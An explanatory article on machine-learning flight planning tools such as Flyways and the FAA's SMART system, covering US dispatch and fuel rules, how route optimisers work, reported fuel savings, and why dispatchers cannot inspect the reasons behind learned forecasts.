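# Machine-learning flight planning tools whose reasons airline dispatchers cannot inspect

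## How a flight is planned and who answers for it

An airline dispatcher is the licensed employee who plans a flight, releases it and follows it from the ground until it lands. Many countries use the title flight operations officer for much the same job. The dispatcher's main product is the flight plan, which sets the route, altitudes, speeds, fuel load and alternate airports for one flight. Computers have helped draw up these plans for decades. Since about 2020, some airlines have also given their dispatchers routes, fuel figures and delay forecasts from machine-learning programs, and a dispatcher often cannot find out why a program gave the answer it did. How much that matters depends on what the dispatcher has to decide and who is responsible for the decision.

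### Preparing one flight

A dispatcher begins planning a flight by checking the weather. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, which bind US airlines, a dispatcher may not release a flight without being "thoroughly familiar" with reported and forecast conditions along the route. The dispatcher must also give the captain every available report of weather that could endanger the flight, such as thunderstorms, clear-air turbulence or wind shear near the ground. The dispatcher then checks the notices to airmen (NOTAMs), bulletins about things like closed runways and out-of-service navigation aids.

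The aircraft can also restrict the plan. An airliner may legally take off with certain items broken if they are on an approved minimum equipment list, but some of those items limit where or how high it can fly. *Advanced Free Flight Planner and Dispatcher's Workstation* (Wilson, Wright and Couluris, 1997), a design study for NASA, includes this list among the dispatcher's inputs, along with the weight limits for take-off and landing and the condition of every airport the flight might use.

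Then the dispatcher chooses a route. Airliners in the United States mostly zigzag between fixed navigational waypoints, and many different chains of them connect the same two cities. According to Kahn (2021), in *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time*, dispatchers rarely build a chain from scratch and instead pick from a short menu of "canned routes" that the airline prepared in advance. A flight from Seattle to Boston might get Route 1 in a strong westerly wind and Route 3 in a wind from the south. Kahn's source was Pasha Saleh, Alaska's director of flight operations, so this account describes one airline. The altitude depends on the winds at each level, turbulence and the aircraft's weight.

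For a domestic flight under instrument rules, the dispatcher must also list at least one alternate airport in the release, in case the aircraft cannot land at its destination. No alternate is required if forecasts for the destination show a cloud ceiling of at least 2,000 feet above the airport and visibility of at least 3 miles from an hour before the expected arrival to an hour after it. If the forecasts for the destination and the first alternate are both marginal, the dispatcher must add a second alternate. Anyone with the forecasts can check whether the release lists enough alternates.

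### How a conventional optimiser finds a route

A conventional optimiser is flight planning software that searches for the cheapest route under a stated cost function and constraints. It represents the airspace as a graph. Each node is a waypoint at a certain altitude, and each edge is a segment the aircraft could fly from one node to the next.

The program first works out what each segment would cost. Flying time is the distance divided by the speed over the ground, which is the aircraft's speed through the air plus any tailwind or minus any headwind. Fuel comes from a performance model of the aircraft type, which gives the burn for a given weight, altitude, speed and temperature. The cost function then turns both into money:

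cost of a segment = (price of fuel × fuel burned) + (cost of a minute × minutes flown)

The cost of a minute covers things like maintenance. An airline that sets it high will get faster flights that burn more fuel.

Because of wind, the shortest route is often not the cheapest. For an aircraft with an airspeed of 450 knots, a direct route of 900 nautical miles against a 50-knot headwind takes 2 hours 15 minutes, while a detour of 945 nautical miles through still air takes 2 hours 6 minutes.

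Constraints remove options before the search begins. If the military has closed a block of airspace, the edges through it disappear, and so do altitudes that the aircraft is too heavy to reach. What remains is a shortest-path problem in which "short" means cheap. The planner that Wilson and colleagues built solves it by dynamic programming, a method that rests on one observation: the cheapest way onward from any node does not depend on how the aircraft got there. If V(n) is the lowest possible cost from node n to the destination, then

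V(n) = the smallest value, over all next nodes m, of [cost from n to m + V(m)]

with V equal to zero at the destination. The program can work backwards from there, node by node, and never has to list every possible route. Real planners need some refinements, because winds change during the flight and because the burn depends on how much fuel is still aboard. Wilson and colleagues used a grid of winds and temperatures in four dimensions (time being the fourth), searched a coarse version first, and then searched finer grids around the best route so far.

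A dispatcher will not do this arithmetic by hand, but the prices, winds and closed areas are all explicit, so an engineer can change one of them and see how the route changes.

### Fuel, and why a delay forecast is a safety matter

Under the basic US rule, *Fuel supply* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a domestic flight must carry enough fuel to reach its destination, then fly to and land at the most distant alternate (if one is required), and then fly for another 45 minutes at normal cruising consumption. Jets on routes outside the 48 contiguous states usually need enough fuel to reach the destination, fly for another 10 percent of that flight time, continue to the alternate, and then hold for 30 minutes at 1,500 feet.

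A second rule governs how to work out these amounts. Whoever computes the fuel must consider the forecast wind and weather, "anticipated traffic delays", one instrument approach with a possible missed approach at the destination, and anything else that may delay the landing. In 2004 a union safety representative asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) what "consider" meant. The agency's lawyers answered in *Interpretation of 14 CFR § 121.647* (2005) that the dispatcher and captain must take every listed factor into account. They added that a flight that fully complied with both rules may lawfully burn into its 45-minute reserve if the need arose from events "not reasonably foreseeable". The question was about missed approaches, but the same reasoning covers traffic delays, which are on the same list.

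A delay that the dispatcher can foresee needs its own fuel, on top of the reserve. Suppose a flight needs 150 minutes of fuel to reach the destination, 25 to reach the alternate and 45 in reserve, for a total of 220. If the dispatcher expects 20 minutes of circling before landing, the total rises to 240, which adds 800 kilograms of fuel at roughly 40 kilograms a minute. If a forecasting program predicts a delay of 5 minutes and the actual delay is 20, the aircraft arrives with 15 minutes less fuel than a good forecast would have given it. If it then has to divert, the shortfall comes out of the reserve. The plan would still have looked correct, because it included fuel for the destination, alternate and reserve. Overestimating the delay is safer but costs money, because a heavier aircraft burns more fuel.

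In this way, a delay forecast affects safety as well as punctuality. Dispatchers have long had poor information about delays. In 1995 the FAA gave airlines much more freedom to file the routes they preferred, and dispatchers then had to predict traffic bottlenecks that government traffic managers had largely handled before. *Distributed Cooperative Problem Solving in the Air Traffic Management System* (Smith, McCoy and Orasanu, 2001) includes dispatchers' comments on the change. One said it was "like shooting ducks in the dark". Another said that the air traffic system had replaced the weather as the biggest source of uncertainty. These are anecdotes from the 1990s, and the tools have improved since. Yet Kahn found in 2021 that dispatchers still judged congestion partly by experience and did not work through the filed plans of all the other aircraft flying that day. Saleh compared doing so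 to solving nine Rubik's Cubes at once. A program that forecasts delays is therefore most useful where dispatchers have the least knowledge to check it against.

### The release and joint responsibility

When the plan is ready, the dispatcher issues the dispatch release, the document by which the dispatcher and captain authorise the flight under stated conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Dispatch release* sets its minimum contents, which include the aircraft, the trip number, the airports including alternates, the type of operation and the minimum fuel supply. Weather reports or forecasts must be attached. A scheduled US airline flight may not start until a dispatcher has specifically authorised it, except when it continues after a short intermediate stop covered by an earlier release.

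The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes the captain and the dispatcher "jointly responsible for the preflight planning, delay, and dispatch release" of a flight. The airline is responsible for operational control as a whole, meaning the authority to start, conduct or end a flight. Under the same code's *Responsibility for dispatch release*, the captain and dispatcher may sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely, so either can stop it on the ground by declining to sign. The dispatcher may let someone else sign a particular release but may not delegate the authority to dispatch. That provision has no exception for plans proposed by a computer, so a dispatcher who accepts a program's route is as responsible for it as if it were their own.

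In *Part 121 Air Carrier Operational Control* (2016), an advisory circular for airlines and inspectors, the FAA justifies this arrangement on the grounds that two people who must coordinate closely should make fewer decision errors than one. The FAA also tells airlines that business objectives must not override the safety concerns of the captain or dispatcher. Two signatures are a weaker safeguard if both people rely on the same figure and neither can see where it came from.

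After take-off, the captain commands the aircraft. The dispatcher monitors its progress, passes on new information, and must cancel or redispatch the flight if either of them thinks it cannot continue safely as planned. If the dispatcher considers the destination unsafe, the captain may keep flying towards it only if the captain sees no safer course, in which case the situation counts as an emergency. According to an FAA legal interpretation (2010), the dispatcher may declare an emergency alone only when the captain cannot be reached, and so cannot use this power to overrule the captain.

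How well this works depends on someone noticing that the plan has changed. Smith and colleagues describe a Boeing 727 flying from Dallas to Miami. The dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead and agreed with the captain on a new route down Florida's east coast, which air traffic control approved. The controller of the next sector then sent the aircraft back to its original route because traffic on that coast was heavy and he had no access to the weather data. The dispatcher had about 30 other flights, thought the matter settled and missed the change. By the time the captain called, the aircraft was circling with little fuel. Storms had closed Miami, and the usable alternates were either under the storms or on the far side of them. The crew finally reached Miami in severe turbulence. Nobody had been careless with the original plan, but each person held part of the information and assumed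 that the others had dealt with the rest.

### Practice outside the United States

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, sets the international baseline. Its standards work differently from US federal law. ICAO's *Operation of Aircraft* (2022) explains that states undertake to conform to a standard, and a state that cannot must notify ICAO of the difference. Under ICAO's standards, an airline may delegate responsibility for operational control only to the captain and, if its approved method of control calls for one, a dispatcher. ICAO therefore allows shared responsibility, which US rules require for scheduled flights.

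European rules give more of the responsibility to the captain. According to EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ORO* (2022), guidance from the European Union's aviation safety agency, the duty to have a system of operational control does not require an airline to have licensed dispatchers. If an airline includes flight monitoring in that system, dispatchers should do the monitoring, and the airline should train them along ICAO lines. The UK CAA, the British regulator, takes the same position on licensing in *GM1 ORO.GEN.110(c) Operator responsibilities*. IATA's *Flight Planning in the Digital Age* (2024), a white paper from the airlines' trade association, distinguishes between dispatch as the primary decision maker and dispatch as a support function, and predicts that such regional differences will last.

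IFALDA, the dispatchers' international federation, wants the US and Canadian model of shared control used everywhere. Its paper for the ICAO Assembly, *Global Standardization of Operational Control in the Era of AI* (2025), calls shared control "highly effective" in managing risk, but it offers no comparison of accident rates, and the federation's members have an obvious interest in the model's adoption. The difference between countries still matters for any evidence about planning software, because a dispatcher in Chicago has the legal power to refuse a plan, while one in some European operations centres may be able to do little more than phone the captain.

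### Workload and the tools that promise to relieve it

US law sets no number of flights per dispatcher. The Code of Federal Regulations requires only "enough qualified aircraft dispatchers" to ensure proper control of each flight. The journalist Karen Kwon reported in *Aerospace America* that a dispatcher at Alaska Airlines typically had about 20 flights to route before the airline brought in a machine-learning tool. Saleh told Kwon that dispatchers flipped between about 19 open browser tabs to collect the information they needed. Over a ten-hour shift, 20 flights leave half an hour each for both planning and monitoring. IFALDA reports, without naming the airlines, that in some countries one person oversees hundreds of flights a day, which leaves a few minutes per flight at best.

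Prepared routes are one way to deal with this shortage of time. A better route may exist that is not among them, but a dispatcher who picks Route 1 because the wind is from the west knows the reason for the choice.

Newer tools search more widely but lose some of that familiarity. A learned model is a program whose behaviour is fitted to past data instead of written out as rules such as "add ten minutes when it rains". To build one that forecasts arrival delays, for instance, developers supply records of past weather and traffic and the delays that followed, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the recorded delays. An advisory tool is software that recommends a plan while a person keeps the authority to accept or refuse it. Flyways, which Alaska adopted, is an advisory tool that contains learned models. A conventional optimiser can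 also be an advisory tool, and it can be combined with a learned model. If the learned model supplies the expected delay on each segment, an ordinary shortest-path search will steer around the predicted delays, and the dispatcher sees only the finished route.

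## Where machine learning has entered flight planning

Software that contains learned models, or that its makers describe as AI, now suggests routes, proposes new ones around storms, forecasts congestion and delays, and predicts fuel burn. The best-documented example is Flyways, from the California company Air Space Intelligence. Most of the information about it comes from the company and from Alaska Airlines, its first customer, and both have reasons to present it favorably.

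### How Flyways makes a suggestion

The company's founders had worked on self-driving cars, where software has to predict what other vehicles will do. According to Kwon, Saleh knew one of them and invited them to Alaska's operations centre in Seattle in 2018. They found dispatchers working from green-text IBM screens and weather charts printed on paper. They spent much of the next two years in the same room as the dispatchers, building a tool they could use under pressure.

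Flyways takes in winds, storms, turbulence, airspace restrictions and the planned and actual movements of other aircraft. Airlines can also connect their preferred weather forecasts, according to Air Space Intelligence's product page, *Flight Management*. The software uses these inputs to predict how traffic and weather across the United States will develop. Alaska Business' *Alaska Airlines Partners with Airspace Intelligence to Optimize Air Traffic Flow* (2021) gives the forecast range as eight hours or more. For a flight from Seattle to Boston, the software estimates how crowded each stretch of the route will be when the aircraft gets there, three or four hours after take-off.

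The software then looks for a better route than the dispatcher's. According to Travel Weekly's *Alaska Airlines shortens flight times and saves money with AI tool*, in the first year the dispatcher analysed the flight and chose a plan as before. If Flyways found a more efficient route, it showed an alert that the dispatcher could accept or ignore. Kwon gives the example of an alert that might propose a slight change of path to get a better wind and cut seven minutes. The search takes seconds, so the software can repeat it. Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that dispatchers used to fix the route about two hours before departure, whereas Flyways can propose several changes within those two hours.

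Flyways handles all of Alaska Airlines' flights together, so a route it suggests may not be the best one for that flight alone. Its maker describes the recommended routes as "weighed by the airline's business objectives and network strategy", and a dispatcher could receive a suggestion that mainly helps a colleague's flight. Older systems built one flight at a time, as Brad Ward, a longtime Alaska dispatcher, explains in Alaska Airlines' *Alaska dispatchers and Silicon Valley are revolutionizing more efficient, sustainable ways* (2021). Two dispatchers sitting across from each other could unknowingly plan two flights to reach Boston at the same moment, and one flight would then have to circle.

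Flyways connects to the airline's existing flight planning system rather than replacing it, so a route suggested by a learned model can end up in a flight plan that looks like any other.

### What the models learn from

Flyways is a set of separate modules. Kahn reports that some of its learned models use supervised learning, which fits a model to past records, and the others use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the program tries many choices in a simulated airspace, receives a score for each result, and gradually shifts towards the choices that score well. Such a model can find routes that no dispatcher has ever flown, but the quality of the simulator and the scoring limits how good the model can be.

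Kwon says that Flyways also learns from dispatchers' past decisions. Its developers match historical weather and traffic with the routes that dispatchers chose in those conditions, and the software learns the pattern. Unlike delay records, which show what happened to a flight, these choices show what dispatchers thought best, including habits and reasons that nobody wrote down. If dispatchers avoided a waypoint for years because of a radio problem that has since been fixed, a model trained on their choices could keep avoiding it.

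Training continues after the software enters service. When dispatchers dismiss a suggestion, the software prompts them for a reason, such as the weather or a route that passes uncomfortably close to something. Developers use the answers in later training, but they have to filter out some of this data, because a model that fitted every refusal would copy the dispatchers and offer them nothing new. The training also depends on how carefully dispatchers answer. A dispatcher with 20 flights to plan may well choose whichever reason closes the prompt fastest, and so put a wrong label in the training data.

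### Savings and acceptance

Alaska Airlines tried Flyways for six months and then signed a multi-year contract. Kwon says the trial began in mid-2020, while Travel Weekly places it in the winter and spring. The airline has since periodically released figures, including some in an article on its own news site about four years of use. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, gives the most recent ones.

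| Period | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month trial | Better route found for 64% of mainline flights; 32% of suggestions accepted; 480,000 gallons of fuel saved | Alaska Business |
| Same trial | 5.3 minutes saved per flight | Kahn |
| January to September 2022 | 2.7 minutes saved per flight; 6,866 metric tons of carbon dioxide avoided | Kwon |
| First four years of use | Better route offered for 55% of flights; 3 to 5% less fuel on flights over four hours; 1.2 million gallons saved in the latest full year | Alaska Airlines |
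| 2026 | About a million gallons saved per year | Rose |

If each flight in the trial got one suggestion, an acceptance rate of 32 percent means Flyways changed about a fifth of mainline flights. Saleh gave Kahn a similar rate, about a third. But he told Travel Weekly, also in 2021, that dispatchers took the advice about half the time. Dispatchers may have become more willing to accept suggestions after the trial, as Alaska expected, or Saleh may have been speaking loosely. Neither rate measures how closely dispatchers checked a route before accepting it.

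The averages per flight probably leave out most flights. A jet that burns 40 kilograms of fuel a minute uses about 13 gallons, so 480,000 gallons would fuel roughly 37,000 minutes of flying. At 5.3 minutes per flight, that comes to about 7,000 flights, or one week's schedule for an airline that Saleh described as flying 1,000 a day. Even allowing for the pandemic, Alaska flew far more than that in six months, so the 5.3 minutes must be an average over the flights that changed route. The airline's claim in Rose's report that Flyways saves tens of thousands of hours in the air is also doubtful, because a million gallons would fuel only about 1,300 hours of flying.

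The yearly total has also grown surprisingly little. The trial saved fuel at a rate of 960,000 gallons a year, when the pandemic had reduced the flight schedule. The carbon dioxide figure for 2022 implies a rate of about 950,000. In 2021 the airline's vice president for public affairs, Diana Birkett Rakow, told Kahn that savings would rise as flying recovered and more dispatchers used the software, but five years later they were still about a million gallons. Dispatchers may have learned from the suggestions and now plan better routes to begin with, or Alaska may have changed how it calculates savings. Each figure compares a real flight with a hypothetical one, so it depends on the route and delays the airline assumes for the hypothetical flight.

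Either way, the saving is small next to the airline's total fuel use. Alaska burned about 750 million gallons a year before the pandemic, and a million gallons is 0.13 percent of that. Jayant Mukhopadhaya, an aviation researcher at the International Council on Clean Transportation, told Kwon that it was "not a huge reduction in fuel burn", but said such improvements need little investment compared with new fuels or hydrogen aircraft.

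### Dispatchers' doubts

Alaska's dispatchers were sceptical at first. Bret Peyton, who runs the airline's operations centre, told Rose that it took a while to convince them that Flyways would help them make decisions and would not "run rogue and make weird decisions". He said they accepted it fairly quickly once they saw results. Jobs were also a concern. Saleh told Kwon that the airline had assured the dispatchers' union from the first day that the software would not replace anyone.

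Some doubts were about particular suggestions. Kahn describes a route that leads straight into what looks like a dangerous storm, because the software predicts that the storm will have dissipated by the time the aircraft arrives. The flight saves fuel if the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, the crew has to find a way around the storm with whatever fuel is aboard. A dispatcher who cannot tell how certain the prediction is has good reason to choose another route, and Saleh said that dispatchers sometimes did. They also turned down routes because the FAA prefers certain routes and might reject the alternative.

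Buckendorf attributes the resistance to a change of habit. Dispatchers had spent 10 or 20 years making decisions from displays of current conditions, and now had to make them from predicted conditions. That is plausible, but Buckendorf treats the doubts as something to get over, and in the storm example they are a sensible response to an uncertain forecast. These accounts quote managers, executives and, in the airline's own article, one dispatcher who likes the tool, but none of the doubters.

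By August 2026 Air Space Intelligence was also working with Delta Air Lines and United Airlines, both much larger than Alaska, and with the US Army and Air Force. Rose gives no acceptance rates or savings for any of them, so nearly everything published about how dispatchers use Flyways describes a single operations centre.

### Fuel, delays and crews at other airlines

Learned models have made less progress in fuel prediction. *AI Takes Flight*, a presentation by Macaulay, IATA's chief information and data officer, calls the use of AI for fuel efficiency in flight operations "relatively immature". It gives several reasons, including poor data, the work of validating a model, regulatory oversight and the need for repeatable, explainable outputs. Many airlines predict fuel burn from their own past flights, but often with ordinary statistical methods. For example, an airline might find that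 one aircraft burns 2 percent more than the manufacturer's tables indicate, and add 2 percent to that aircraft's fuel plans. A dispatcher can understand that correction without special training.

Macaulay also points out that route optimisation is not new, so a product advertised as AI flight planning may be a conventional optimiser, with or without a learned forecast attached. Her example of AI-supported flight planning is the airline TUI, which uses it to avoid contrails, the trails of ice cloud that form behind aircraft and can warm the climate. She does not say what kind of model TUI uses.

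Some tools help manage delays but do not plan routes. American Airlines has used an AI-supported system at its major hubs to judge whether it can briefly hold a departing aircraft for connecting passengers without causing a bigger disruption later in the day. The calculation covers the aircraft's next flights, the crew's legal hours and gate availability. The dispatcher of a held flight still has to account for the delay, because a later departure can mean different weather and traffic.

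Jeppesen ForeFlight, the best-known supplier of conventional planning software, introduced its first AI agents for airlines, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, on 6 October 2026, according to *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* (Ryan, 2026). One helps crew members trade trips, another helps planners build crew schedules, and a third evaluates possible responses when an aircraft or a crew becomes unavailable. None of them chooses a flight's route, altitude or fuel. The company says that they present the reasoning behind each recommendation and leave the decision to people, but Ryan's report does not establish whether learned models produce the recommendations. The company was still looking for airlines to join a development phase, with a broader release expected in early 2027.

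Dispatchers begin their day by reviewing NOTAMs. In July 2026 Jeppesen ForeFlight also began offering pilots AI-written summaries of these notices in plain language, with the originals kept alongside. A reader who doubts a summary can check it against the original notice in a minute, but can't check a predicted delay this way.

Industry surveys give little indication of how many dispatchers use such tools. Macaulay reports that about 83 percent of airlines are adopting AI broadly across operational decisions and passenger services, and that 63 percent use it in core operations. "Core operations" could mean anything from maintenance to gate assignment, and an airline with one small project might count itself among these users.

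### Rerouting around bad weather

When a storm blocks a departure route, an airline and the FAA traditionally agree on a new one by voice, one flight at a time. NASA's *Digital Flight Rerouting Capability* describes a system that shows dispatchers and controllers the same information, finds flights that would benefit from another route, and passes messages between them. NASA built it with the FAA and three major US airlines and ran it in live operations around Dallas and Houston over four years. The system works on individual flights but is meant to reduce delay across a whole metropolitan area.

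NASA confirms that the system includes machine learning, listing machine learning services among what it is now handing over to the FAA and the airlines. It reports that the system predicted the departure runway correctly more than 90 percent of the time. The system's predicted departure times were also better than those of the FAA's existing traffic system at every airport tested. These predictions matter because a longer route is only worth flying if it avoids a wait, and the length of the wait depends on when and from which runway the aircraft takes off.

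The system identified 3,870 candidates for rerouting at Houston in the 2025 fiscal year, and airlines approved 62 percent. That is nearly twice the acceptance rate in the Flyways trial, but many of NASA's candidates were facing a delay, while Flyways offers alternatives to plans that dispatchers already consider good.

NASA's totals are hard to reconcile. It reports that each rerouted flight saved close to an hour of total delay across all flights in the area. If every flight approved for a reroute had flown it, Houston alone would have saved about 2,400 hours in a year. Yet NASA projects savings of only 1,800 hours a year for the ten busiest US terminal areas combined. Many approved reroutes presumably never took place, perhaps because controllers could not fit them in or the storm moved on.

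There is less evidence that airlines use these tools for aircraft already in the air. Air Space Intelligence advertises Flyways for every phase of flight, and Alaska Business reported in 2021 that Flyways evaluated active flights as well as planned ones. But Saleh told Travel Weekly that year that Alaska was not yet using the en-route functions in its operations. The airline's later article describes real-time support for managing flights but gives no count of the reroutes that followed.

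### The FAA's SMART system

On 22 June 2026 the FAA announced in *MODERN SKIES* (2026) that it had chosen the same company, Air Space Intelligence, to supply two linked systems. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026). One system, Flow Management Data and Services, will be the new technical core of the FAA's national command centre, where managers balance the number of flights against the capacity of airports and airspace. The other, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), looks for conflicts between schedules and routes before aircraft depart.

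SMART manages traffic and can output a new route for a particular flight, but it does not produce a flight plan with fuel and alternates. It probably contains learned models, though this is unconfirmed. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, says that it predicts traffic flows "using AI" but does not specify the type. The aviation magazine *Flying* reported before the launch that officials expected predictions up to six months ahead. No weather forecast reaches that far, so at that range the system must rely mainly on airline schedules and typical conditions.

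SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. FAA specialists in Washington review the results and send recommendations to the command centre in Virginia, which passes them on to the facilities responsible for the airspace. Local managers there decide whether to act on them (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). The airline's dispatcher does not take part in this review, but has to replan the fuel if a flight's route or departure time changes.

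The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 for flights at three Washington-area airports. On 10 November it announced an expansion to the airspace of all 22 US en-route control centres, which Pope reported the next day. The agency said that 180 flights had by then taken new routes with SMART's help, and put the average saving per flight at 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons. That is three or four flights a day and about 14,000 gallons in total, a small sample on which to base a national rollout.

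In October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the first stage until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation period. If that period began at launch, the national expansion came 50 days into it. The FAA's November announcement did not address the questions about testing and training.

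Three days after the expansion, on 13 November, the FAA stopped departures nationwide. The timing raised suspicions about SMART, but the agency ruled it out because SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Aero Crew News' *Senate Grills Duffy on November Ground Stop, ATC Modernization Accountability* (2026) links the stop to a telecommunications disruption during a contractor's installation work. Ryan's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026) reports that 24 House Democrats told the FAA in a letter on 24 November that they had still received no substantive information proving it had properly validated SMART. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of deployment.

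Under the contract, the same company supplies forecasts to both airline dispatchers and the FAA. When Kwon wrote about Flyways, Peng Wei, an engineering professor at George Washington University, told her that route planning software probably drew less regulatory scrutiny than cockpit electronics, partly because the FAA reviews the routes. That review is most useful when the FAA's information is independent of the airline's. If Flyways and SMART share forecasting models or data, a dispatcher in Seattle and a traffic manager in Virginia could both underestimate the same queue of aircraft, and each could take the other's agreement as confirmation.

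## What makes the reasons behind a flight plan hard to inspect

A planning tool is opaque to users who cannot find out why it gave one output rather than another, so it can be opaque to some users and not others. An engineer at Air Space Intelligence might be able to work out why Flyways recommended a northern route to Boston, while the dispatcher who signs the release cannot. A reason also has to explain why the tool did not recommend another route. A 60-knot tailwind makes a route fast, but it explains the choice only if the other routes had less favorable winds.

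An opaque tool may still be accurate. A delay forecast can be right nearly every time even if nobody can tell how the tool produced it. Inaccurate tools can also be easy to inspect, since anyone holding a misprinted fuel table can trace the wrong answers it produces. An opaque tool can be predictable too. A dispatcher may learn that a program always avoids Chicago on summer afternoons without learning why. Complicated software need not be opaque either. A conventional optimiser compares a vast number of segments, but an engineer can add up the costs behind each comparison.

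### Four sources of opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), a paper about machine learning in general, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy, users' lack of technical training, and the complexity of the models. In flight planning, the dispatcher's screen can be a fourth source of opacity, and each of the four has a different remedy.

Secrecy is the easiest obstacle to remove, at least in principle. Kwon describes Flyways as proprietary, so outsiders cannot read its code or examine the data behind it. A contract could give an airline's engineers or an auditor access to both. That would not help most dispatchers much, because they study weather, regulations and aircraft performance, and do not need to understand machine learning to get a licence. Training or a colleague who understands the software could help them.

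Even an expert with full access to a model can find it too complex to interpret. Some learned models add up the results of several thousand small decision trees, each of which changes the prediction by a fraction of a minute. Anyone with the model can repeat the calculation exactly, but nobody can shorten it to a reason that a person would recognise.

The screen can leave out information that the software has calculated. A program might predict a 4-minute wait at the destination, with a wait of up to 25 minutes quite possible, and display only "saves 7 minutes". Youlton, Amblard and Coupe report in *Quality of Candidate Flights and Submission Prediction in Collaborative Digital Departure Reroute* that NASA's departure rerouting tool calculates the probability that a reroute will save more than the airline's chosen minimum. A dispatcher could use that probability without understanding the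 model that produced it.

Kahn reports that Flyways can explain its recommendations fairly easily because it consists of separate modules. This is partly plausible, because if one module predicts congestion and another predicts storms, the screen can show which prediction favoured the new route. The dispatcher would then know that the route avoids a predicted ten-minute wait, but not why the congestion module predicted it.

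### A route that saves seven minutes

The seven-minute saving in Kwon's example came from a better wind, which a dispatcher can confirm from the published forecast. But a saving of the same size can also come from a forecast that the dispatcher cannot check.

Suppose a dispatcher has planned a flight from Seattle to Boston over 2,250 nautical miles, which takes 270 minutes at a ground speed of 500 knots. The tool suggests a route of 2,275 nautical miles, which takes 273 minutes at the same speed. The longer route reaches Boston from a direction that the tool predicts will be less crowded, with a wait of 4 minutes before landing instead of 14. In total, the suggested route would take 277 minutes and the dispatcher's 284, so the suggestion would save 7 minutes.

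| Claim inside the suggestion | Can the dispatcher recompute it? |
|---|---|
| The new route is 25 miles longer | Yes, from the positions of the waypoints |
| The ground speed is 500 knots on both routes | Yes, from the published wind forecast |
| The extra three minutes of flying burn 120 kilograms of fuel | Yes, from the aircraft's performance tables |
| The route crosses no closed airspace | Yes, from the NOTAMs |
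| The route avoids storms | Yes, if the tool uses the published weather forecast |
| Fewer aircraft will approach Boston from that direction | No, this is a learned forecast |
| The wait will be 4 minutes and not 14 | No, this is a learned forecast |
| Controllers will grant the route | Only in part |

A dispatcher can recompute a claim from the published wind forecast, which is independent of the tool, though the result may still be wrong if that forecast is. If the tool makes its own storm forecast, as Flyways does, the dispatcher cannot get that forecast from an independent source.

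In this example, the original route is better on every figure the dispatcher can recompute. It is shorter, takes less time to fly and burns less fuel in cruise. The saving depends entirely on the predicted ten-minute difference in waiting. If the two directions are equally crowded, the suggested route takes three minutes longer.

Conventional planning software would not check the reason for a Flyways route. Saleh told Skift that a dispatcher who likes a Flyways route essentially copies and pastes it into Alaska's Jeppesen system. That system can calculate the route's distance, time and fuel as it would for any other. But according to Alaska Business, airlines' existing systems did not take other traffic into account, so they had no congestion forecast to compare with the one from Flyways.

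The same trade-off is explicit in NASA's departure tool. According to Youlton and colleagues, the airline sets a threshold in minutes for each alternative route, which usually reflects the extra distance and the airline's willingness to use that route. The tool proposes the route if the predicted delay saving exceeds the threshold. The airline can inspect the threshold, but the proposal still depends on predicted take-off times.

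### Predicting what controllers will allow

Controllers can undo the saving by refusing the route. The best figures come from a trial of another NASA tool, Dynamic Weather Routes, at American Airlines. It looked for quicker routes for aircraft already in flight and showed them to dispatchers, who could pass them to the pilots, who then asked the controller. Evans, Lee and Sridhar report in *Predicting the Operational Acceptance of Airborne Flight Reroute Requests using Data Mining* that dispatchers never reviewed 78 percent of the suggestions, partly because they were too busy and nobody watched the tool all the time. Dispatchers found 65 percent of the rest acceptable, and 40 percent of those led to a route change with an observed saving. Together, these rates mean that fewer than 6 percent of all suggestions led to an observed saving.

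The 526 flights that benefited saved 3,290 minutes in total, or just over six minutes each. Controllers may have rejected as many as 38 percent of the routes that dispatchers accepted. If the same rate applied to the Boston flight, and a rejection added no time, the expected saving would fall from seven minutes to 4.3. Controllers also modified most of the routes they approved, so aircraft often flew a route that neither the tool nor the dispatcher had chosen.

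A dispatcher can partly judge the chance of approval by checking whether other aircraft use the route. In Evans and Lee, *Predicting the Operational Acceptance of Route Advisories*, 97 percent of the routes that controllers accepted also appeared in records of ordinary route changes, compared with 69 percent of those they rejected. If controllers grant 62 percent of requests overall, these figures imply that a route in the records has about a 70 percent chance of approval and one that is not has about a 14 percent chance. Checking the records therefore mainly helps a dispatcher spot routes that controllers will probably reject, since a route in the records is only slightly more likely than average to be approved.

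Evans and colleagues trained several models to predict controllers' decisions. The best, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), used data from the Fort Worth area only and had an F-score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect. The researchers trained the models on records partly because even experts find it hard to explain everything that drives a controller's decision. If controllers cannot fully state their own reasons, a forecast of their decisions will be hard to explain even if the model is simple.

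### Legal, sound and better

A dispatcher checking the Boston route can ask whether it is legal, whether it would still be sound if a forecast were wrong, and whether it is better than the alternatives.

A dispatcher can check most of a plan's legality by comparing the finished plan with the rules, without knowing the tool's reasons. The release must list enough alternates, the fuel must cover the required amounts and the route must avoid closed airspace. Traffic delay is an exception because US rules require the dispatcher to consider it. If the tool forecasts a 4-minute delay without explaining why, it is harder to judge how much delay the dispatcher could reasonably have expected.

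To check that a plan is sound, the dispatcher has to recalculate the fuel using a worse value than the forecast. If the Boston flight waits 14 minutes instead of 4 and then has to divert, the extra ten minutes come out of its 45-minute reserve. Another 400 kilograms of fuel at departure would cover them. The dispatcher can do this calculation without knowing why the program predicted a 4-minute wait, but has to know that the plan assumes one, and a screen that shows only the seven-minute saving omits that.

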